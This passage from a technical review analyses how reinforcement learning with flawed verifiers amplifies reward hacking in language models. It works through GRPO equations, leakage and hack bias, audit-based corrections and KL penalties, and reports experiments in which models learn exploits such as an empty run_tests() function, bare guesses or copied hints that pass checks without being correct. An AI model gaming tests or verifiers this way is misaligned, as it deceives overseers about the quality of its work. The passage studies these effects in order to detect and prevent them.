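The factor $C$ measures how concentrated the responses are. It is 2 when there is one kind of correct response and one kind of incorrect response, and smaller when either group includes several kinds. Since $C$ and $\sigma$ are positive, the sign of $J$ determines whether incorrect responses die out (positive) or take over (negative). When $J$ is zero, the equation predicts no systematic change. So verifier errors would affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, unless they push $J$ to zero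 or below.

For the paper, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the unit test results at chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
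|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results clearly support the boundary at zero. They are weaker evidence about where training ends up, because the runs with a $J$ of 0.3 were still well behind the clean run when training stopped. The two settings with that value also learned at different speeds, so $J$ alone doesn't determine the speed. The equation allows for this difference because the speed also depends on $\sigma$. When most responses are wrong, false positives make the rewards vary more than false negatives do, so GRPO divides by a larger $\sigma$.

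When $J$ is zero, the theory predicts no systematic change, but individual runs can still change a lot by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports thirty runs with random rewards, for which $J$ is zero. With four rollouts per group, five of fifteen runs gained more than ten points of accuracy. One rose from 27% to 76.5%, while another fell from 17.5% to 0.5%. None of the fifteen runs with eight rollouts per group gained more than ten points, although the paper cautions that this comparison is too small to establish an effect of group size.

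### A wrong strategy that always passes

The equation assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of incorrect response at the same rate. This is true when the verifier's errors are random flips, but not when there is an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response and which a policy can learn to trigger, from random errors, which it can't learn to trigger.

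Suppose 20% of responses are correct, 1% are exploits and 79% are ordinary mistakes, and the verifier accepts every correct response and every exploit but no ordinary mistakes. It accepts one in eighty incorrect responses, so the false-positive rate is 1.25% and $J$ is 0.9875, almost perfect. Yet an exploit has the same expected advantage as a correct response. The false-positive rate averages over all incorrect responses, but under group scoring with pass-or-fail rewards, a strategy's expected advantage is proportional to its own acceptance rate minus the policy's overall acceptance rate.

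Training on this prompt reduces the incorrect responses at first, because the ordinary mistakes disappear, but the exploits remain. Once exploits are the only incorrect responses left, the false-positive rate is 100% and $J$ is zero. The initial $J$ applied only to the initial mix of incorrect responses, which training has changed.

If the verifier also rejects 5% of correct programs, perhaps because they run too slowly, $J$ still starts at about 0.94, but the exploit now has a higher acceptance rate than correct programs. It therefore eventually takes over, by the concentration result of Barzdukas and colleagues. To prevent this, the exploit's acceptance rate has to be lower than that of some honest strategy on the prompts where the two compete, which a positive average $J$ doesn't guarantee.

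*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers, using Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Random flips slowed training but barely affected final accuracy, in agreement with *Rate or Fate?*. The researchers then made the verifier accept any response containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. When it was "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below that of clean training.

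A third verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 its false-positive rate was almost 100%, so in nearly every group all the samples received the same score, and learning stalled. Collapse could occur even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. These triggers were artificial, but real test suites also make systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false positives that persist on particular tasks, which an average error rate hides.

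### An easy reward added to a hard one

Many training runs combine several rewards, as the LeetCode environment does when it pays 0.5 for code that compiles. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, ask what happens when one of them is much easier to earn. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. The policy chooses among three actions, with the following probabilities of each outcome:

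| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | $c$ | 0 | $1-c$ | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | $c$ | $(1-c)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-c)(1-\rho)$ |

$c$ measures how compatible the rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that a primary-favouring response succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards. The combined reward is *symmetric* if it has the same value for primary-only success as for auxiliary-only success. An equally weighted sum of the two rewards is one example.

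Theorem 1 covers any symmetric rule under which earning one reward is worth more than earning none, and earning both is worth at least as much as earning one. If $c$ and $\rho$ are below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. The two actions earn both rewards equally often. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns one reward, while the primary-favouring action sometimes earns none. The primary-favouring action's expected reward is therefore lower by $(1-c)(1-\rho)$ times the value of a single reward. Since GRPO's advantage never falls when a rollout's own reward rises, the auxiliary-favouring action also has the higher expected advantage under any current policy.

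It doesn't necessarily gain at every step. Li, Woo and colleagues computed the average updates for a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the null action, 0.05 for the auxiliary-favouring one and 0.45 for the primary-favouring one. They set $c$ to 0.1, $\rho$ to 0.9 and the group size to eight. When the two rewards are simply added, the auxiliary-favouring action earns 1.10 on average and the primary-favouring one 1.01.

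As in the three-action example from Mei and colleagues, the more common action gains first. Here that is the primary-favouring action, which starts out nine times as common as the auxiliary-favouring one. As the null action disappears, the average reward approaches 1.01. The primary-favouring action then has almost no advantage, while the auxiliary-favouring action still earns 0.09 more than the average. After 10,235 iterations of GRPO, the auxiliary-favouring action reaches a probability of 99%. If correctness accounts for 90% of the true value and the auxiliary reward for 10%, the policy ends with a value of 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always choosing the primary-favouring action.

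The same effect appeared in language models. Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps and measured how often at least one of four answers to a new problem was correct. Training on correctness alone gave 48% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. With an equal reward added for answers under 200 tokens, the models wrote bare guesses about nine tokens long, and the figures fell to 14% and 22%.

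In two other tests, responses that earned only the auxiliary reward became dominant, whether they were rare or common before training. The first test gave the auxiliary reward to any negative final answer, which was correct on only about 5% of problems. Negative answers rose from less than 1% of responses to virtually all of them, and the two models ended up solving 3% and 4% of problems. In programming, a reward for finishing within three milliseconds, too fast for any correct program, had a similar effect. Before training, 64% of the smaller model's programs already exited this quickly, and by the end it solved none of the held-out problems.

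### With and without the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. (It also changes how the loss depends on response length.) Bay and Yearick prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, both methods move the policy in the same direction, away from the group's failures and towards its passes. The size of the step is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. On a single prompt, the average updates therefore lead to the same winner at different speeds.

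When methods are compared at a fixed learning rate, one that only learns more slowly can look safer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the advantage of the only passing response in a group of eight about threefold. In the two-reward model, Dr. GRPO took 22,445 iterations to reach 99% auxiliary-favouring responses, roughly twice as many as GRPO. In the mathematics experiments, both methods had collapsed by the end of training.

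Across many prompts, the division can change which strategy gains. Suppose that on half the prompts, honest attempts pass 5% of the time and an exploit passes 40% of the time. On the other half, honest attempts pass 50% of the time and the exploit never passes. Honest attempts pass more often overall (27.5% against 20%), so under Dr. GRPO a policy with one set of strategy weights for all prompts shifts towards honest attempts.

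GRPO with groups of sixteen multiplies the exploit's lead on the hard prompts by about 3.3 but its deficit on the others by only 1.9, so the exploit gains while it is rare. The practical effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation depends on the training set. On the mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick studied, very easy and very hard prompts contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it.

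With three or more reward levels, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which action wins, even on a single prompt. Suppose the auxiliary reward is a small fraction of the primary one, and no response can earn both. Without the division, the action with the higher expected reward wins, which is the primary-favouring one if this fraction is below $\rho$. Under GRPO, shrinking the auxiliary reward may have no effect. If no response in a group of eight earns the primary reward and only one earns the auxiliary reward, worth 0.001, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.

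Li, Woo and colleagues found that when $\rho$ was 0.3 and the start favoured the auxiliary-favouring action, that action won at every auxiliary-to-primary reward ratio they tried, down to one-thousandth. When $\rho$ was 0.9, GRPO was safer than Dr. GRPO, because the primary-favouring action won under GRPO whenever the primary reward was larger, whereas under Dr. GRPO it won only when the auxiliary reward was less than 90% of the primary reward.

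The same arithmetic limits the effect of partial penalties for exploits. If a monitor cuts an exploit's reward from 1 to 0.1 and the other fifteen rollouts earn 0, the exploit still gets an advantage of +3.87. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that lowering its reward to that of a failure only stops training from reinforcing the exploit in such a group. To discourage the exploit, its reward must be lower than that of a failure.

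Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small reward differences and shrinks large ones. This may explain why *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO was the most resistant method under an extreme reward. RLOO, which is equivalent to subtracting the group mean without dividing, was persistently vulnerable. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's dilution of extreme rewards. That protection shouldn't extend to a reward that is always either 0 or 1, because it has no extremes to dilute.

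### Paying for the easy reward only after the hard one

Since shrinking the auxiliary reward isn't reliable, Li, Woo and colleagues make it conditional. Their *trust-anchored gating* pays it only to responses that also earn the primary reward. For two rewards $R_P$ and $R_A$, each 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda$ at 1, as in the experiments, a response earns 1 for both rewards, 0.5 for the primary alone and nothing otherwise. An auxiliary-only response now scores no better than a complete failure. In the two-reward model, the primary-favouring action wins from any such start, provided that $\rho$ is above zero and $c$ is below 1. In the run described above it reached 99% after 395 iterations.

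With gating, the language models kept most of their accuracy. Under the brevity reward, they scored 45% and 58% on mathematics, compared with 48% and 63% when trained on correctness alone, and their responses were 33% and 44% shorter. Under the reward for negative answers, their accuracy matched training on correctness alone. A fixed weighting was less dependable. Giving correctness 90% of the weight kept negative answers from taking over in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

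To choose the primary reward, Li, Woo and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward separately and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token on the trained model's own responses. They reason that a reward with a shortcut pulls the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. Correctness moved the policy least in every setting, and each auxiliary reward moved it at least 2.8 times as far.

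Gating works only if exploits can't earn the primary reward. In the LeetCode environment, passing the tests would be the natural primary reward, and an empty run_tests() function earns it in full. Gating would remove the 0.5 reward that a failed program gets for compiling, but the exploit would still earn as much as an honest solution.

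## Theory: when updates to one strategy also move the other

In the softmax equations, each strategy has its own logit. But in a language model, the same parameters determine the probabilities of both a working binary search and an empty run_tests() function, so an update that makes one more likely usually changes the probability of the other too.

The size of this side effect depends on the *score* of each response, which is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters. A small step along the score of response A makes A more likely and changes the log-probability of response B in proportion to the dot product of the two scores. If the product is positive, reinforcing A also makes B more likely. In a table with separate logits for every prompt, the scores of responses to different prompts always have a dot product of zero, and responses to the same prompt affect each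 other only because their probabilities must add up to 1.

Li and colleagues tested how sharing a wrong answer across problems affects the rate of exploits. They trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer, the exploit, for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, exploits made up 12.8% of accepted responses. Afterwards, they averaged 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. When each problem got its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the share of exploits.

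Because the problems share a network, an update on one problem changes how likely a wrong answer is on all of them. The answer becomes more likely if the verifier accepted it and less likely if the verifier rejected it. The rise to 16% is weak evidence by itself, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. The contrast was much larger with sampled GRPO, where the exploit share rose by 66 percentage points when all the problems shared a wrong answer and fell by 10 when none did.

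### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues derive a general formula for the effect. They sort responses by outcome into correct ones (G), exploits (H) and rejected ones (N). Acceptance $p$ and exploit share $q$, both pooled over prompts, are

$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p}$$

Each group also has an average score, $s_G$, $s_H$ or $s_N$, which weights its responses by their probabilities. This average equals the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability.

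With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is $p$. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, there are two ways to write its gradient $g$:

$$g = p\big[(1-q)\,s_G + q\,s_H\big] = -(1-p)\,s_N$$

Multiplying the first form by $1-p$ and the second by $p$, then adding them, gives

$$g = p(1-p)\big[(1-q)\,s_G + q\,s_H - s_N\big]$$

The log-odds of exploits to correct responses have the gradient $s_H - s_G$. Under plain gradient ascent they therefore change at the rate $(s_H - s_G)\cdot g$, which splits into two terms:

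$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

The exploit share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. *Hack bias* is the push toward exploits that comes from rewarding them. It is never negative and grows with the exploit share. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* can have either sign. It is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over failures also favours exploits over correct responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier work on training from preference comparisons, in which Moya and others traced a model's reliance on irrelevant features to a bias term and a correlation term.

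### A two-dimensional example

Moya and colleagues use a simple geometry that makes both terms easy to compute. Two numbers describe each response, and the policy has one parameter for each number. The first number is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. The second can represent how much the response looks like a shortcut. Exploits are at (1, 1), correct responses at (1, −1) and failures at (0, μ).

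The differences between the groups' scores equal the differences between these points. From correct responses to exploits the difference is (0, 2), so hack bias is $4q$. From failures to correct responses it is (1, −1−μ), so leakage is $-2(1+\mu)$. The exploit share therefore grows when $q$ exceeds $(1+\mu)/2$:

| Position of failures (μ) | Leakage | Exploits gain on correct responses if their share is above |
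|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | 75% |
| 0 | −2 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| −1 | 0 | 0% |
| −1.5 | +1 | 0% |

At μ = 0.5, failures look somewhat like exploits, as a botched attempt to overwrite the tests would, so learning to avoid them also steers the policy away from successful exploits. At μ = −1, failures look no more like shortcuts than correct responses do, as with an honest program that has a bug. Learning to avoid these failures doesn't discourage exploits, and only hack bias remains. At μ = −1.5, failures look even more painstaking than correct work, so learning to avoid them also steers the policy away from painstaking work.

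The same formula covers plain softmax policies as special cases. If correct responses, exploits and failures each have their own logit, the threshold is 50%, which matches the rule that the more common of two equally rewarded responses increases its lead. If the policy can't make working programs more likely without also making broken ones more likely, $s_G$ equals $s_N$ and leakage is zero. The formula then gives how fast an exploit that always passes grows relative to honest attempts with a fixed success rate.

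Failures also matter because the probability that training takes from them moves to other responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response also lowers that of most others and concentrates probability on the most likely one. If a model's most likely response is an exploit, penalising the model's rare failures could therefore make the exploit more likely.

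### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing exploit share doesn't have to reduce correctness, since acceptance may be rising fast enough to make up for it. The probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$, so it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from turning failures into accepted responses, and the second is the loss from the shift towards exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

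Writing $B$ for the bracket in the growth formula and $v$ for $(1-q)s_G + q\,s_H - s_N$, the condition becomes

$$q\,B > (1-p)\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side shrinks as failures disappear, so if $B$ settles at a positive value and the scores stay bounded, correctness must eventually fall, even if it rose at first. Once few failures remain, exploits can become more common only by replacing correct responses.

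When μ = −0.5 and initial acceptance is two thirds, an exploit share of 0.1 gives a $B$ of −0.6, and exploits become less common. With a share of 0.3, $B$ is 0.2 and the two sides of the condition are 0.06 and 0.34, so correctness rises for now. With a share of 0.5, the two sides are 0.50 and 0.42, so correctness falls from the start.

Moya and colleagues ran these three cases as a contextual bandit, a learning problem with a prompt, a single choice and a reward. It had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, random noise around the group positions, and exact gradients. Averaged over ten draws of the noise, correctness rose throughout training when the initial exploit share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell throughout when it was 0.5. Acceptance rose in all three cases. A small neural network policy that learned its own features showed the same patterns.

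The middle run is the most informative because a 30% exploit share would have shrunk with separate logits. Leakage stayed near −1 during this run, while hack bias started at 1.2 and kept growing. Without the noise, correctness in this case climbs from 47% to about 53%, peaks when acceptance reaches about 84%, and then declines. Moving only the failures also changed the outcome, with correctness continuing to rise at μ = 0.5 but starting to fall after a brief increase at μ = −1.5.

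### The digit task

Moya and colleagues test the theory in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, using a digit-replacement task. A prompt might give the rules 1 → 21 and 2 → 12 and ask for the conversion of 121122. The correct answer is 211221211212, but the verifier checks only the final 12, so the model can pass by copying a misleading hint in the prompt.

Over twenty rounds of GRPO, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, averaged over five random seeds. The exploit share rose from 56% to 98%. Each of these measures moved in the same direction in all five runs. When training started from a second model, whose demonstrations included fewer failures, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

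Fewer failures alone can't explain this, because correctness would have gone up if each prompt had kept its ratio of correct responses to exploits. But the experiment doesn't isolate leakage as the cause. Exploits already outnumbered correct responses at the start, so a policy with separate logits would also have moved towards them.

Better evidence of something like leakage comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case, with a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. They kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without that prompt. The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind.

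Half of the reasoning in the training examples mentioned test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so the honest answers probably came with hack-related reasoning. Training on the same answers reduced hacking when the prompt was left in. Training GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, on the honest answers without the prompt also reduced hacking. The effect of reinforcing honest answers therefore depended on the reasoning that came with them and on how often the model already hacked. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

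### Why the training record cannot identify exploits

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is the same with or without exploits. They compare two runs that have the same model, verifier and random choices, and differ only in the definition of a correct response. Both runs sample the same first response, receive the same reward and make the same update, so they also sample the same second response, and so on. An alarm based on the record alone therefore goes off equally often in both runs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

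Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help identify them. In the digit task, the verifier would give the same rewards if every accepted answer now labelled correct were wrong and every accepted answer now labelled an exploit were right. Any method that labels accepted responses from the record would therefore mislabel each one under one of the two definitions of correctness. No adjustment to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without fewer correct responses, because the two definitions require opposite changes. This includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

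*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved a related result for agents in general. A robot that observes a high reward for standing in the shower may suspect that this reward is false, but without some assumption about how rewards go wrong, it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

Real exploits can still leave a pattern in the gradients. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compressed the gradient of each response into a short vector and sorted the vectors into two clusters. On programming problems whose prompts leaked the solution, this method detected exploits with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. The clusters came without labels, so Wang and colleagues had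 strong language models inspect sixteen examples from each to determine which one held the exploits. Those judgments supplied the outside knowledge that the theorem requires.

### Correction from audited responses

Moya and colleagues add this knowledge through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is correct. The simplest correction adds to every update a step that lowers the probability of audited exploits. Because correct responses depend on the same parameters, this step can lower their probability too.

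Their *projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of the step that lies along the reward gradient $g$. What remains doesn't affect how fast acceptance is currently growing, so any probability that the correction takes from exploits must go to correct responses. If the audits cover all exploits, the total probability of exploits falls when

$$\lambda\,\lVert (\nabla p_H)_\perp\rVert^2 > \nabla p_H\cdot g$$

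Here λ is the strength of the correction and ⊥ marks the part of the gradient perpendicular to $g$. In the two-dimensional example with μ = −0.5 and three equally likely groups, any λ above about 0.76 is enough.

In the digit task, the corrected runs ended as follows, in percent of test responses:

| Accepted responses audited | Correct, with projection | Exploits, with projection | Correct, without projection | Exploits, without projection |
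|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2 | 1.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Half | 93.9 | 5.2 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| A quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing, and the results were only slightly worse. The projection made no clear difference to the final result, but it sped up learning. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

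These results come from favourable conditions. The audit labels were exact because a program could compute the right answer. Each correction step was at least as long as the optimiser's step, so the audits influenced training at least as strongly as the reward did.

For the theoretical guarantee to hold over a whole stretch of training, the audits must also cover every exploit the policy might produce, and the perpendicular part of the gradient must stay strong enough relative to the exploit share. Random auditing can replace full coverage on average if every accepted response has some chance of being selected, but a small sample of audits may give a poor direction for any single update.

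Which verifier errors people find and fix also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors from a verifier. One stopped it from accepting a wrong answer that had worked on every problem, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers specific to single problems. The first repair left true accuracy 38 points higher than the second at the larger of two learning rates, and 8 points higher at the smaller.

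### From the model to real training

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but real test suites sometimes do. When they do, the growth formula still holds among accepted responses, but the correction no longer guarantees that correctness rises, because rejected correct responses can disappear faster than accepted correct ones increase.

The analysis also keeps the verifier fixed, but developers add tests when they discover an exploit. A new test turns the exploit into a failure, so the exploit share drops before the policy changes. The test would also move the average failure closer to the remaining exploits, like raising μ in the example. If those exploits resemble the one the test caught, leakage should then work against them.

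The choice of starting model is probably the largest limitation. Moya and colleagues deliberately trained theirs on exploits, which made up 39% of its responses before reinforcement learning began, so the digit task can't show how a rare exploit becomes common. Hack bias is proportional to the exploit share, so it is close to zero for an exploit as rare as overwriting the tests was in the untrained Qwen3-4B. Whether such an exploit gains on correct responses then depends mostly on the sign of leakage.

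Evidence on such rare exploits is mixed. Li and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026) as an example of reinforcement learning amplifying exploits that were very rare at first. The cheating in that study also carried over to LeetCode problems, though at lower rates than on an easier benchmark. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied naturally occurring errors in test suites and found no amplification in any of three model families. The share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat in two families and declined slightly in the third.

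Li and colleagues suggest that editing the test file works on every problem, while an error that exploits a gap in one problem's tests helps only on that problem, so training on the other problems makes the error less likely. This explanation fits their multiplication experiment, but nobody has yet measured the effect in the language models concerned.

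## Theory: when honest solutions and exploits can both persist

Most of the equations so far predict that only one strategy will remain. They assume endless training, usually on one prompt, with exact averages and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If any of these assumptions fails, honest solutions and exploits may both remain. Measured exploit rates sometimes level off, as in the Countdown-Code experiments.

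### When failures run out

Suppose the policy can adjust the probabilities of honest solutions, exploits and failures separately, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to both kinds of accepted response. Under the plain gradient, the log-odds of exploits to honest solutions then change at the rate

$$(p_H - p_G)\,p_N$$

where $p_N$ is the failure rate. The more common of the two gains on the other, but the shift slows in proportion to the failures that remain. A policy that starts with 40% honest solutions, 30% exploits and 30% failures changes as follows:

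| Failures | Units of time | Exploits as a share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 43% |
| 10% | 6 | 39% |
| 1% | 67 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 15% |

Honest solutions would eventually displace exploits, but the last step in the table takes about eight times as long as all the earlier steps combined. A run that stopped at 99% acceptance would still produce exploits in more than a quarter of its responses.

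GRPO follows the same path at a different speed. In the large-group equations of *Rate or Fate?*, dividing by the standard deviation makes the speed of the shift fall with the square root of the failure rate, so the mixture freezes later. With small groups, many updates disappear because every rollout in the group receives the same reward. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this as $p^n + (1-p)^n$, where $n$ is the group size and $p$ is the acceptance rate. At 99% acceptance, about 85% of groups of sixteen contain no failure and provide no learning signal.

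This kind of coexistence requires honest attempts to become reliable. If the policy can only choose between strategies, and honest attempts keep failing a fifth of the time, an exploit that always passes keeps earning more reward on average, so the policy uses it more and more often.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty can hold both strategies in place permanently. For a given prompt, the policy maximises

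$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $y$ runs over the options the policy can choose between. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and then sets the derivative for each option to zero:

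$$R(y) - \beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and absorbing everything that is the same for all options into the normalisation, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts is therefore their starting ratio times $e^{(r_H - r_G)/\beta}$. When the rewards are equal, this factor is 1 and the ratio stays at its starting value.

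Suppose the reference model tries an exploit once for every 400 honest attempts. The exploit always passes and honest attempts pass 40% of the time, so the gap in success rates is 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^6$, or about 403, which makes the two strategies almost equally common. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 keeps exploits below 5% of attempts, while halving it to 0.05 raises them above 99%. Each strategy makes up at least a tenth of attempts only when $\beta$ is between about 0.073 and 0.158.

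That calculation assumes the policy controls only the choice of strategy. Suppose instead that it controls whole responses, and that 160 of the 400 honest attempts pass for every one exploit. The ratio of exploits to passing honest attempts stays at 1 to 160, so exploits end up at about 0.6% of responses.

A real model probably lies between these cases, since it can improve its programs but can't adjust every response independently. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal optimum. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, even a slightly higher acceptance rate outweighs it, so training tends towards policies that repeat a few accepted responses. This prediction is qualitative, but it implies that equal rewards alone don't preserve a mixture of honest solutions and exploits. An empty run_tests() function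 is short and works on every problem, so it seems like an easy response for such a policy to converge on.

A finite training run may also end before it reaches the optimum. *Rate or Fate?* shows that in its model a KL penalty replaces the all-or-nothing outcome with a single stable mixture, but reaching that mixture can take a long time. In the example with near parity, the plain gradient takes about 430 units of time just to bring exploits to a quarter of attempts.

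Li and colleagues note that training in practice often uses little or no KL penalty, so many runs lack this protection. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards one outcome to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing its source. The paper instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. But if the verifier accepts an exploit, this method should make it as probable as an honest solution, however rare it was at the start.

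### Different winners on different prompts

Suppose honest attempts pass 80% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones, while an exploit earns the reward 60% of the time on both, perhaps because a monitor catches the rest. If the policy can learn a different strategy for each kind of prompt, it will end up solving the easy prompts honestly and using the exploit on the hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, half of all attempts will then be exploits, even though the policy settles on a single strategy for each prompt.

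If the policy has to use the same strategy weights on every prompt, only each strategy's average pass rate matters. Honest attempts pass 45% of the time overall, less often than exploits, so exploits replace them even on the easy prompts. Honest attempts would replace exploits on all prompts if more than about 71% of the prompts were easy.

Neural networks fall somewhere in between, because learning on one prompt partly carries over to others. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the push on the log-odds from each kind of prompt also reaches the other kind. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of exploiting change at these rates:

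$$\text{easy: } -0.2 + 0.5s \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } 0.5 - 0.2s$$

Honest attempts persist on the easy prompts as long as $s$ is below 0.4. They persist more easily under the plain gradient, because the hard prompts stop moving the model toward exploits once nearly all their responses are exploits. Honest attempts on the easy prompts can then recover if they haven't become too rare by then.

Even an exploit that never fails can coexist with honest solutions. If the policy adjusts the probabilities of honest solutions, exploits and failures separately on each prompt, whichever kind of accepted response starts out more common on a prompt takes over there. The model can then end up solving some prompts honestly and using the exploit on the rest.

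In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues found that how far an exploit spreads depends on how many prompts it works on. They recommend that audits check whether the model already produces, across prompts, the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Auditors also need exploit rates for individual prompts, because an overall rate of 50% could come from a model that mixes strategies on every prompt or from one that always exploits on half of them.

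### Strategies that small groups miss

If an exploit has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each rollout, it would never appear on about 73% of prompts after twenty groups of sixteen rollouts per prompt. The model can therefore end up with different strategies on prompts that started out identical, unless an exploit discovered on one prompt spreads to the others.

Chance also affects the two strategies differently. If one exploit passes while fifteen honest attempts fail, the exploit gets a large positive advantage. But when the other fifteen attempts are successful exploits, an honest attempt gets zero advantage if it passes, because the whole group has passed, and −3.87 if it fails. A lucky honest solution therefore can't help the honest strategy recover as long as the exploits keep passing.

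Some evidence suggests that small groups neglect rare correct solutions. *F-GRPO* (2026) proposes a variant of GRPO meant to preserve them and compares the two methods with eight rollouts per group. For each of 97 mathematics prompts, the researchers picked the five correct responses that the untrained model was least likely to write. Compared with ordinary GRPO, training with the variant gave these responses a higher total probability on 89 of the prompts and a larger share of the correct responses in the test pool on 77. The comparison shows that the training method affects rare solutions, but not whether missed samples are the cause.

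Over a long run, random sampling is more likely to remove one of two equally rewarded strategies than to preserve both. In the genetic-drift model of *Rate or Fate?*, the variance of a strategy's frequency in a group is $p(1-p)/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the strategy becomes rare, so a strategy that drifts close to zero tends to stay there.

### The argument that one strategy always takes over

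Huang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning without a penalty soon concentrates nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. They studied different ways of reasoning through mathematics, science and coding problems, so applying their result to exploits is an inference.

They define a strategy as a group of responses that reinforce one another and react alike to other updates. If $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the scores of responses $i$ and $j$, the two are neighbours when $K_{ij}$ is positive and

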